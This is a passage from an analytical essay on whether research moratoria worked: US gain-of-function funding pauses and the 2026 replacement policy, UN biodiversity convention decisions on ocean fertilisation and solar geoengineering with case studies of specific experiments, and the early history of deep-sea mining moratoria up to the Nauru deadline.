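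On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and suspended it elsewhere at least until the replacement was ready. Its definition of the research was based on an experiment's possible results, such as a pathogen that is more harmful or more resistant to treatment, and was not limited to particular viruses.

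The wider definition changed which projects stopped. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so an accident with it is very unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic people feared in 2012. Some of the other projects dealt with antibodies and had no direct connection with altering a pathogen. The first pause stopped about half as many projects, and the government then released nearly half of those.

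The replacement policy was due in early September 2025. The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that it replaces rules built around a limited list of pathogens with ones based on the possible consequences of the research.

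The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An experiment falls under the ban if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes, and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A federal agency may still fund an experiment that only has the potential to produce one of these outcomes, but a new independent body must review it first.

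The new body will have a different job from the P3CO group. Under P3CO, reviewers could approve a project they expected to create a more dangerous virus if the knowledge was worth the risk. The new reviewers have to make sure that a project will not do banned research, and each applicant has to submit a plan for preventing it. The second pause has therefore led to a ban on federal funding with no intended end for the most dangerous experiments, and to another review process for cases near the boundary.

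However, the boundary is not very clear. A footnote to the definition says reviewers should weigh the possible harm of research against any contribution to vaccines and other medical measures. If they can do that while deciding whether an experiment is "dangerous", some of the old balancing of risks and benefits will return. Otherwise, the ban could cover a lot of routine work, because microbiologists often study how germs resist drugs or infect new hosts.

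This helps explain why people on both sides of the old argument dislike the policy. Lipsitch, who defended the 2014 pause and has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the new rules could prove too permissive or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also describes supporters of tighter regulation who fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules. By contrast, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single clear standard replacing several complex and subjective ones.

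The policy does deal with two old complaints. P3CO left the decision to refer a project with the agency's own staff. Now the lead researcher has to state in writing whether a proposal falls into either group, and a university panel has to assess any that might. The new body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers answered no, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years, so they have a strong reason to be careful, and perhaps to avoid the area.

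Publishing the policy did not end the suspension, because the projects must also wait until the review body exists and the funding agencies have issued their own guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, gives the agencies 90 days to set up the body and 120 days to publish the guidance, which put the deadlines at 18 October and 17 November 2026. The policy itself allows 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist and told them to keep monitoring for agency guidance. It also repeated NIH's statement that the flagged projects remained paused, a year and a half after the order.

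Both pauses therefore had the same weakness. The government made the end of each pause depend on its own paperwork, and officials faced no consequences when the paperwork was late. The delays hurt researchers, who could do little to shorten them.

The rules have not lasted long either. P3CO was in use for several years, but its successor was already slated for replacement the day before it was supposed to take effect. All of these policies came from the White House or a department, so a new administration can rewrite them without Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists bills that would create an independent federal review or ban federal funding. A law would be harder to undo, but also harder to correct if the definition turned out to be wrong.

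### What the pauses cost

The best-documented drawback of the first pause is delay. Roughly a dozen projects that did not receive an exception waited for up to three years, unless the researchers removed the disputed experiments. Some could not restart immediately when the pause ended. *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*, a news report from that day carried by UW–Madison, says officials had not yet decided what to do about a handful of influenza and MERS studies.

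Some researchers claimed greater harm, telling journalists in 2014 that the pause endangered routine work on seasonal flu vaccines and slowed the response to MERS, which was then infecting people in the Middle East. The complaint about MERS had some merit, because half of the exceptions NIH granted were for MERS projects, but the exceptions also reduced the harm. Delaying a project by a few months does real harm, but much less than preventing a vaccine, and nobody has identified a particular vaccine or treatment that the pause prevented.

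Such a loss would be hard to find, and the benefit of the pause is just as hard to see. When the Government Accountability Office later examined what gain-of-function research of concern had produced, it reviewed literature and other sources from 2019 to 2024 and interviewed eight experts on biosafety and biosecurity. This is a sensible way to learn what completed research has achieved, but it can't show what the stopped projects would have found, and it may miss scientists who moved to safer topics because they no longer trusted the funding.

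The evidence on the second pause so far is mostly warnings and the 40 suspended projects. The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the affected scientists, says the 2026 policy will make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports similar fears among infectious disease experts. These people know the field well, but they have an interest in its funding. The suspension of so many tuberculosis projects is stronger evidence than their predictions, because it has already happened and those projects have little to do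 with pandemics.

### Did the work move?

An obvious risk in 2014 was that laboratories would continue the research with money from a foundation, a company or another government. There appears to be no systematic study of whether any did.

The pause seems unlikely to have pushed much research abroad. The research needs expensive high-containment laboratories, and American agencies paid for a large share of it, including some of the work in the Netherlands. A Dutch team that relied on an American grant was therefore still subject to the pause. The experiments also offered little private profit, unlike the fertility treatments that patients will travel abroad to buy. But nobody collected the data that would have shown whether research moved.

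A dispute in 2022 showed how hard it can be to tell who is funding an experiment. Researchers at Boston University had combined parts of two variants of the covid virus to learn why one caused milder disease. NIH officials said they would have wanted to discuss the work beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIH money had only helped develop the tools. No pause was in force at the time, so the university was not avoiding one. But the case suggests that a laboratory with several sources of funding could continue a paused experiment without clearly breaking any rule.

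Much stronger claims about evasion come from the argument over the origin of covid. Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) quotes a longtime NIH official who told *Vanity Fair* that since the moratorium everyone had "gone wink-wink" and done the research anyway. The official is anonymous and named no project. The remark may reflect a common attitude at the agency, but it is not evidence that any particular laboratory broke the rules. The official also said that banning gain-of-function research would mean banning all of virology, so he may have used the term much more broadly than the pause did.

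A better-documented case is a grant for bat coronavirus research that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaigning group U.S. Right to Know, describes how NIH managers flagged some of the proposed experiments during the pause and sent them to an internal committee. NIH decided that the pause did not cover the work, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a virus behaved more dangerously than expected. Critics think this decision was wrong. Either way, the scope of the pause depended on a prediction by the funder's own staff, which is the same problem the auditors later found in P3CO.

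The grant began in the first half of 2014, months before the pause, so the pause cannot have caused the collaboration, and the case does not show that the pause pushed research to China. The decision about the grant also does not establish where covid came from, which scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about. Somebody who believes the virus escaped from a laboratory would need separate evidence to blame the pause or its exemptions.

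The 2026 policy may make displacement easier to detect. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding will have to tell their main funding agency each year about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research funded by others. The agencies will treat these reports as confidential business information where appropriate, so outsiders may learn little from them. A company with no federal grants will not have to report anything, although the government warns that failing to adopt similar safeguards could count against it if it later applies for federal money. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping privately funded research altogether would require a new law. Ten years earlier, the advisory board had asked the government to find a way to oversee that research.

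## What became of the UN biodiversity convention's stop on geoengineering?

The American funding pauses worked because laboratories needed the government's money. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty under which almost every country has promised to protect wildlife and ecosystems, had no such leverage. Its member governments, known as the parties, meet about every two years and adopt decisions by consensus. In a 2008 decision they called for a stop to ocean fertilisation, and in 2010 for a stop to geoengineering more broadly.

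Herzog and Parson, who studied past moratoria to advise on this one, divide geoengineering into two families. The first removes carbon dioxide from the air, which acts on the cause of warming but takes decades. In ocean fertilisation, for example, a ship spreads iron or another nutrient, plankton grow and absorb carbon, and some of that carbon may sink when they die. The second, solar geoengineering, reflects a little sunlight back into space, for instance with a mist of fine droplets high in the atmosphere. It could cool the planet within about a year, and some methods would cost hundreds or thousands of times less than getting the same cooling by cutting emissions. But it would do nothing about the growing acidity of the oceans. If people used it for decades without cutting emissions and then stopped, the suppressed warming would return within months.

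The convention's parties treated ocean fertilisation and solar geoengineering as one problem. Ocean fertilisation now has international rules, although the binding version had still not taken effect eleven years after governments adopted it. Solar geoengineering has no comparable rules, and companies and a British government agency are working on it.

### What the parties agreed

The 2008 decision was mainly a response to business plans. In 2007 Planktos, an American company, proposed to spread iron in the sea near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits for the plankton it hoped to grow. That November, members of the London Convention, the 1972 treaty on dumping waste at sea, judged that too little was known to justify large operations of this kind.

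The biodiversity convention's parties went further when they met in Bonn the following May. Their decision, *Biodiversity and climate change*, asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, including an assessment of the risks, and a "global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanism". It exempted small research studies in coastal waters, but governments were to authorise a study only if it was needed to collect specific data, and only after a thorough assessment of its effects on the sea. Nobody could use these studies to sell carbon credits or for any other commercial purpose.

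Oceanographers objected to the coastal limit. A shortage of iron limits plankton growth mostly in waters far from land, so an iron experiment near the coast would often be pointless. An expert group at UNESCO's ocean commission complained of "unnecessary and undue restriction" on legitimate science, in a statement reproduced in the mailing-list post *Ocean Fertilization policy on stage at the United Nations General*.

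The 2010 decision, made at a conference in Nagoya, Japan, covers far more activities than the 2008 one, but in weaker terms. In 2008 the parties "requested" one another to prevent fertilisation, whereas in Nagoya they only invited governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to "consider the guidance below". The stop on geoengineering is item (w) in that guidance, a long list of suggestions about climate and wildlife. The Convention on Biological Diversity's official page, *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, gives the full wording.

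Item (w) covers any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight, or increases the absorption of carbon from the air, on a large scale and in a way that may affect biodiversity. A footnote excludes equipment that captures carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air. It also makes the definition provisional until somebody develops a more precise one. Two years later, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related geoengineering*, the parties listed four definitions without choosing between them.

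The exemption for research changed too. The parties dropped the coastal limit, which made sense for a text that also covers the atmosphere. They instead required a "controlled setting" and compliance with the convention's article making each country responsible for damage it causes beyond its borders. A controlled setting could mean a laboratory or a well-managed outdoor experiment. Josh Horton of SRM360 reads the exemption as covering small outdoor experiments. The requirement for a prior environmental assessment supports his reading, since a study in a sealed laboratory would hardly need one. A test too small to affect any living thing is arguably outside the text's scope anyway.

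The conditions for ending the stop also changed, perhaps by accident. The 2008 text requires both an adequate scientific basis and a global regulator before fertilisation can go ahead. The 2010 text says that "in the absence of" global regulation, no geoengineering should take place "until" there is an adequate scientific basis and appropriate consideration of the risks. Taken literally, this means that global regulation would end the stop, but so would adequate science and consideration of the risks without it. Horton's summary lists governance, science and risk assessment together, as though all three were required, and most of the negotiators probably intended that. But neither text names anyone to decide whether the science is adequate. Because the conference works by consensus, a single government could prevent it from declaring that the conditions had been met.

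### Whether this is a moratorium at all

Campaigners against geoengineering have called the 2010 decision a moratorium ever since. Horton calls that description misleading. He says the parties asked countries to consider adopting a moratorium, and that no country had done so when he wrote in 2025. Herzog and Parson agree in effect, because they count the decision among eighteen proposals for a geoengineering moratorium, not among the twelve moratoria that took effect. Even *UN to extend freeze on geoengineering* (2016), an article on the campaigning website Geoengineering Monitor, quotes Andrew Light, a former American climate official, who read the text the parties were about to adopt that year as a "plea" and not a ban.

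The convention's decision is not binding, but it could still have had an effect. The recombinant DNA halt of 1974 was not binding either, but the biologists who called for it were doing such experiments themselves, and they stopped. The test for the convention's decision is whether governments changed what they did or allowed.

There is little sign that the parties carried out the decision. In 2012 they invited one another to report on the measures they had taken under item (w), and the convention's staff sent out requests in November 2013 and February 2015. Only Bolivia, Britain, Canada, Estonia and France replied. In their 2016 decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *Climate related geoengineering*, the parties noted that "very few Parties responded" and repeated the invitation. Governments with no geoengineers may have had nothing to report, so the lack of replies does not prove that they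 ignored the decision, but it does mean that nobody can show it was carried out.

In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental group, recommended that countries adopt a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering and on large outdoor experiments. In 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended one for the whole European Union. Every EU country already belonged to the biodiversity convention, so the advisers probably did not think an effective moratorium was already in place.

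The United States signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it, so it is not a party. Oceans Plastic Cleanup's *COP9 Biological Diversity 2008* notes that by 2016 it was the only UN member state that had not ratified. The parties also addressed their guidance to "other Governments", but an American official could reasonably reply that the United States had agreed to nothing. Its absence matters more for geoengineering than for most subjects on the convention's agenda, because much of the research and much of the private money is American.

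The 2010 decision is therefore best described as an international call for a moratorium. The 2008 decision could more reasonably be called a moratorium, because the parties directly asked each other to prevent a specific activity and another treaty body was already working on the rules.

### Ocean fertilisation: rules, but not yet binding ones

Spreading iron from a ship looks a lot like dumping, and governments already had permit systems for dumping. In October 2008, five months after the Bonn meeting, members of the London Convention and its stricter successor, the London Protocol of 1996, resolved that only legitimate scientific research on ocean fertilisation should go ahead, and that officials should judge each proposal individually. The resolution was not binding, and it did not limit research to coastal waters.

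Within three months, the conflict between the two texts affected a research project. In January 2009 the German ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town to carry out LOHAFEX, an Indian and German experiment that would spread about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Southern Ocean. Environmental groups protested that this broke the Bonn decision. The environment ministry of Germany, which had hosted the Bonn conference, agreed with them. The German research ministry told the scientists to wait while outside experts reviewed the plan. About two weeks later it let them proceed, after the reviewers found no reason to expect environmental damage and considered the experiment compatible with international law. The team fertilised a patch of about 300 square kilometres and monitored it for over a month. Small crustaceans ate much of the plankton, and little carbon sank.

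The site was far out in the open ocean, so on any ordinary reading the experiment did not qualify for the coastal exemption, but Germany allowed it anyway. The Bonn decision still had some influence. It gave one ministry grounds to object and led to a review that probably would not otherwise have happened at such short notice.

In 2010 the London treaties' members adopted a framework for reviews of this kind. Officials first check whether a proposal is really research. It must address a scientific question and go through peer review, the team must commit to publishing the results, and nobody may make money directly from the experiment. If the proposal passes, the applicant has to assess the site, the likely effects on marine life, and ways to limit and monitor the risks. Experiments of any size must be reviewed. The framework was close to the regulatory mechanism that the biodiversity convention's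 parties had asked for, but it was not legally binding.

Two years later, in July 2012, a company belonging to the village of Old Massett, on the Haida Gwaii islands off western Canada, spread roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific, several times more than any scientific experiment had used. The villagers hoped to revive their salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. Russ George, who had previously run Planktos, was one of the project's leaders. The release was too large and too far offshore for the Bonn exemption, and it had a commercial purpose. Most of the world learned of it from the press in October, while the biodiversity convention's parties were meeting in Hyderabad.

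Canada belonged to both treaties. Its environment department investigated under the national law on dumping and searched the company's offices in 2013, but no prosecution appears to have followed. The non-binding rules had delayed a government-funded experiment that experts considered harmless, but they did not prevent a much larger commercial one. Voluntary restrictions often have this weakness because they work best on people who have to ask an official for permission or money, and these people are usually the more careful ones.

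However, the Haida Gwaii release encouraged governments to strengthen the rules. In October 2013, the London Protocol's parties adopted a binding amendment that forbids them to allow anyone to place material in the sea for any listed type of marine geoengineering, unless the listing provides for permits. Ocean fertilisation is the only type listed, and only legitimate research can get a permit. The parties can add other types later.

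The amendment comes into force once two-thirds of the Protocol's parties, about 36 of fifty or so, have accepted it. By the end of 2024, eleven years after its adoption, only about six had: Britain, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Some countries have already put similar rules into their own law, as Germany did in 2018. Herzog and Parson doubt that the amendment matters much in practice, because neither the United States nor Russia belongs to the Protocol and evidence was growing that fertilisation is a poor way to remove carbon.

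That second reason makes it hard to say what the restrictions achieved. Scientists carried out about a dozen iron experiments in the open ocean between 1993 and 2009, then none on that scale for more than a decade. The new rules and the bad publicity from Haida Gwaii may each have discouraged further experiments. When a Canadian group proposed an iron release off Chile in 2017, Chilean scientists opposed it and it did not go ahead. But LOHAFEX had also been a disappointment, which gave funders less reason to pay for another experiment.

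The biodiversity convention does not deserve most of the credit for the rules. The London Convention's scientific advisers issued a statement of concern about iron fertilisation in June 2007, almost a year before the Bonn decision, so its member governments would probably have acted anyway. The Bonn decision added pressure and a demand for global regulation. Even so, ocean fertilisation is the part of geoengineering where the outcome came closest to what moratoria are usually meant to achieve. Most of the activity stopped, and officials wrote standards for deciding which research to allow.

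### Why solar geoengineering got no framework

Nobody had a permit system for the stratosphere to adapt in the same way. When the biodiversity convention's parties asked for a study of the gaps in regulation in 2010, they added that global controls might "not be best placed" under their own convention. In 2012 they listed other candidates, including the climate and ozone treaties, the law of the sea, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN General Assembly, and recorded that there was "no common understanding" about which should be responsible. They also acknowledged that general international law, such as the duty to assess environmental effects, would be an incomplete basis for global regulation. So governments had called for a stop until suitable rules existed, but had not made anyone responsible for writing them.

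Switzerland twice proposed work on geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members discuss environmental policy. In March 2019, it and about ten other countries proposed that the UN's environment programme assess geoengineering and the options for governing it. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. In February 2024, it made a narrower proposal for an expert group on solar geoengineering. This time, much of the resistance came from African countries and several Pacific and Latin American ones, which feared that an expert group would make the technology respectable and wanted the assembly to endorse not using it. Other governments would not accept that, and Switzerland withdrew this proposal too.

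The two proposals asked only for a report and a committee, and neither would have regulated anything. Their failure suggests that the main obstacle was disagreement about what regulation would be for. People who want more research see rules as a way to make experiments acceptable to the public, while opponents who think humans should never manage the climate this way see the same rules as a first step towards doing it. Both groups could sign the 2010 decision because it postponed the question of what regulation was for.

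The scientific condition is just as hard to meet. Small experiments can show how particles behave, but not what a global programme would do to the monsoon. Herzog and Parson describe the worry that any experiment big enough to answer such questions would also create vested interests strong enough to resist later control. If that is right, nobody could obtain an "adequate scientific basis" without doing something close to what the parties wanted to stop. Computer models and studies of volcanic eruptions can provide some of the missing evidence, but people who distrust the technology are unlikely to accept models as proof that it is safe.

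Regulation has also become less urgent, and governments seldom put much effort into regulating something that nobody is about to do. Planktos had a ship and a business plan in 2007, but in 2016 Herzog and Parson wrote that nobody was operating or proposing geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate. They expected decisions about real use to be decades away.

The closest thing to international rules on solar methods again comes from treaties about the sea. In 2023 the London treaties' members expressed concern about four more marine techniques and said that countries should defer anything beyond legitimate research. Two of the four would reflect sunlight, one by brightening clouds over the ocean and the other by making the ocean's surface more reflective. The statement is not binding and does not cover the release of particles in the stratosphere from aircraft or balloons, the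 method that worries people most.

### What stopped the experiments

Two cancelled experiments are often cited as evidence that the stop is working. SPICE, a British project, planned in 2011 to send a balloon about a kilometre up on a hose and spray roughly 150 litres of water, to learn how such equipment behaves in the wind. Campaigners opposed it as a step towards deployment, the research council postponed it, and the project's leader cancelled the outdoor test in 2012. Herzog and Parson attribute this to concerns about inadequate public consultation and conflicts of interest. Those concerns came partly from a patent application on related technology that involved people connected with the project. The 2010 decision did not apply to the test, because a small spray of water could not plausibly affect biodiversity.

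SCoPEx, a Harvard project, aimed to release up to a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and study how the particles spread. In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of the region, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The project's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the public. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any dust.

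In a third case, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt in 2024 from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The city council had not known about the experiment in advance. It stopped the spraying and then voted not to let it resume, although the city's consultants had found no significant health risk.

Local or organised opposition is enough to explain what happened in all three cases. The United States did not belong to the convention, and in Sweden there was nothing to release. American scientists were not carrying out many more experiments than scientists in countries that had agreed to the 2010 decision, as they should have been if it had been the main barrier. Opposition could also stop experiments without a UN decision. Herzog and Parson mention two small trials that would have injected carbon dioxide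 into the deep ocean, both cancelled because of public opposition in the early 2000s, years before the Bonn meeting.

Money was also scarce. Herzog and Parson found that several groups had proposed field experiments on reflecting sunlight, but none had funding as of 2016. Funders were under pressure from people who thought the research urgent and others who thought it reckless, so they avoided large commitments. Some work continued under other descriptions, including a Russian and an American study that each released particles in the lower atmosphere and also answered ordinary scientific questions about clouds and aerosols. Herzog and Parson think that such isolated experiments, often with private money or unclear purposes, aroused a lot of opposition and taught scientists little.

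Experiments have gone ahead in countries that belong to the convention when a funder was willing and the local public did not object. Since 2020, Australian scientists have sprayed seawater over parts of the Great Barrier Reef, with government support, to test whether brighter clouds could protect coral from heat. Most Australians care about the reef, and the researchers presented the work as a way to save it. The 2010 decision applied to them just as it had to the SPICE team.

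The German environment ministry did rely on the convention when it objected to LOHAFEX, and campaigners regularly cite the 2010 decision when they oppose a project. Horton thinks the decision's effects have been mainly political, because it encouraged some people to push for tighter restrictions. A funder who is already nervous might well use a UN decision as a reason to refuse a grant, and such refusals rarely leave a record. So the decision probably strengthened the opposition somewhat, but there is no good evidence that it would have stopped any of these experiments by itself.

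### Those who went ahead

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, without asking permission. Each carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and he could not say whether they had reached the stratosphere. His company, Make Sunsets, then became the first to sell solar geoengineering. It sold "cooling credits", on the theory that a gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

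After the press reported the launches, Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It cited the risks, the lack of notice or consent and, according to reports at the time, the convention's 2010 decision. This is the clearest case of a government acting on the decision, but SRM360 could not establish whether Mexico turned the announcement into law. Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada within weeks, a clear case of displacement to the one country outside the convention. The move showed how easily a balloon company can relocate, though it did no measurable harm because the amounts of sulphur were far too small to change the climate. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in 2025.

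Stardust, a much more serious Israeli-American company, is developing its own reflective particles and equipment to spread and monitor them. It says it would deploy them only if governments asked it to. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $60 million from investors, bringing its total to $75 million. Critics object that a company with patents and investors has a strong interest in governments saying yes, and that outsiders cannot check particles whose composition is secret. The 2008 decision ruled out commercial uses of the fertilisation studies it exempted. The exemption in the 2010 decision has no such clause of its own. That decision is also addressed to governments, so a company has to follow it only where a government requires it to.

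Britain has gone furthest in spending public money on geoengineering research. In May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research, announced 21 projects in a programme of about £57 million. Most involved modelling, laboratory work or ethics, but five included plans for small outdoor experiments. One team would pump seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. Another would send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere on a balloon and bring it back down, without releasing any. ARIA requires an environmental assessment and consultation with local people before any outdoor work, and the government says it does not plan to use solar geoengineering.

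Those safeguards are similar to the ones in the 2010 exemption, so Britain can reasonably argue that the programme complies with it. Britain had accepted the decision in 2010, when SPICE was getting under way, and the parties reaffirmed it in November 2024. Six months later, British scientists had funding for several outdoor experiments. The decision was still in place, but there was now more money and political support, which suggests that a lack of these had been holding the research back.

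In the United States, Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Violations in Florida carry up to five years in prison. SRM360 counted proposed bans in 37 states and in Congress between 2023 and July 2026. Many supporters of these bills believe the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. Horton expects bans aimed at imaginary spraying to have little practical effect, because there is nothing for them to stop. They could still prevent a real experiment later, and none of the bans has a termination condition. The firmest prohibitions on solar geoengineering are therefore in a country that never joined the convention, and the convention had little or no influence on them.

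### What the parties decided in 2024 and 2026

At the 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties addressed geoengineering again in two paragraphs of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024). In one, they reaffirmed the 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation, item (w) of the 2010 decision, and the geoengineering decisions of 2012 and 2016, and they urged parties, and encouraged other governments, "to ensure their implementation". In the other, they again invited governments to report what they had done.

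ETC Group (2024), which campaigned for the text, says it "went further than the original decision". The parties did use a stronger verb, urging governments where they had previously invited them. But the earlier decisions did not change, and it is unclear how a government would "ensure" the implementation of an invitation to consider guidance. In one of the reaffirmed decisions, from 2016, the parties also noted that more research and sharing of knowledge is needed. A government could fund small experiments or forbid them and still claim to be following the 2024 text.

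According to ETC Group, Pacific island countries led by Fiji proposed a stronger passage warning that marine and solar geoengineering could have "serious and irreversible impacts" on biodiversity, and the negotiating group sent it to the final session as agreed text. The adopted decision does not include the passage.

The parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's early draft on biodiversity and climate change referred to the 2024 decision and covered guidelines for using ecosystems to limit climate change and adapt to it. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts. The convention's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), covers nearly 50 decisions and does not mention geoengineering. A major change is therefore unlikely, but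 the press release could easily have left out a paragraph that only reaffirmed the earlier decisions again.

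## Did calls for a pause stop deep-sea mining or move it?

Governments created a body to write rules for deep-sea mining, which they have not done for geoengineering. It has been working on the rules for commercial mining since 2011 and has not finished them, and no company has begun mining the deep seabed commercially. But one company has stopped waiting for the rules and has asked the US government for permission instead.

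Mining companies are mostly interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie on the mud four to six kilometres down, and the main field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. A machine would crawl across the seabed, suck up the nodules with the top layer of mud, and send them up a pipe to a ship. Some animals live on the hard surface of the nodules, which take millions of years to form. Mining would remove that habitat and stir up sediment that drifts elsewhere. Nobody knows how far the damage from a full-sized mine would spread.

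### The 1969 resolution

The first attempt to stop seabed mining came before anyone could do it. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that, until an international regime for the seabed existed, states and persons "are bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" beyond national waters. It also declared that nobody should recognise a claim to any part of the area. Developing countries sought this bargaining moratorium because they feared that richer ones would take the best sites while diplomats were still discussing how to share them.

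The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969), gives the vote as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. Most industrial countries voted no or abstained. Countries disagreed mainly about whether to wait. Two weeks earlier, a committee had voted 99 to 1 for further study of international machinery to govern the seabed, according to a United Nations (1969) press release.

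The United States argued that a moratorium would slow the development of mining technology, and predicted that coastal states would claim more of the seabed to put it outside the moratorium. It also pointed out that General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, however they are worded. Most of the countries with the money and engineers to mine had not agreed to stop, so the resolution did little to restrain them.

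A year later the UN General Assembly (1970) adopted a declaration of principles with no votes against. It called the international seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and recognised that the existing law of the high seas had no substantive rules for exploiting it. The United States supported the declaration, but in June 1980 Congress passed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980), which created "an interim procedure" for licensing American companies, "pending adoption of an international regime". The earlier resolution and the act were both meant for the years before a treaty, but the resolution called on everyone to wait, while the act let Americans prepare to mine.

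Congress explained why in the act's findings, which are still in the US Code (2023). A treaty might take a long time to negotiate and longer to put into practice, while companies needed many years of investment before they could produce anything. Legal uncertainty would discourage that investment. Congress also stated the American legal position that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other users. The act claims no sovereignty over the seabed. It also included a short moratorium, allowing no commercial mining before 1988.

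Nobody mined commercially after 1988 either. Several industrial consortia had tested equipment in the Pacific in the 1970s, and one lifted hundreds of tonnes of nodules in 1978. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the act, issued four exploration licences in 1984. The companies had ignored the 1969 resolution, but they lost interest when metal prices stayed too low to make mining worthwhile. The resolution therefore deserves very little credit for the decades without mining.

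The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of humankind and created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there. President Reagan refused to sign. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty*, a conservative critique, explains that American negotiators saw the common heritage principle as a way to redistribute wealth and technology that conflicted with private property and free enterprise. A 1994 agreement removed much of what industrial countries disliked, and most of them joined. The US Senate never approved the treaty, so the 1980 act remained in force.

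The 1969 resolution was meant to apply until an international regime was set up. That regime has existed since 1994 and has more than 170 member states, but it still has no rules under which anyone could open a mine.

### What is stopping mining now

The Authority has never adopted a moratorium. It adopted rules for exploring for nodules in 2000 and for two other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012. By July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). These contracts allow a company or state agency to survey an area and test equipment, but not to mine commercially. To mine commercially, a contractor needs the Authority to approve a separate exploitation plan, and the Authority is still negotiating the regulations for exploitation. Diplomats call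 the exploration and exploitation rules together the mining code.

This is a de facto moratorium, and it confuses even its supporters. The Center for Biological Diversity's title urges governments to "maintain" a moratorium, but in the text the group's representative hopes the meeting will produce one.

Nobody declared the stop, so it has no written condition for ending. In practice it ends when the Authority's 36-member council adopts the regulations. This requires consensus, so any one member can block it. If the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, recommends a mining plan, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. A government that wants to prevent mining can therefore hold up the regulations on its own, but might be unable to stop a particular mine.

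### The deadline Nauru set

Under the 1994 agreement, if a member state says that a company it sponsors intends to apply to mine, the council has two years to finish the regulations. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan, using the treaty and whatever rules exist. Lawyers disagree about whether this obliges the council to approve the plan.

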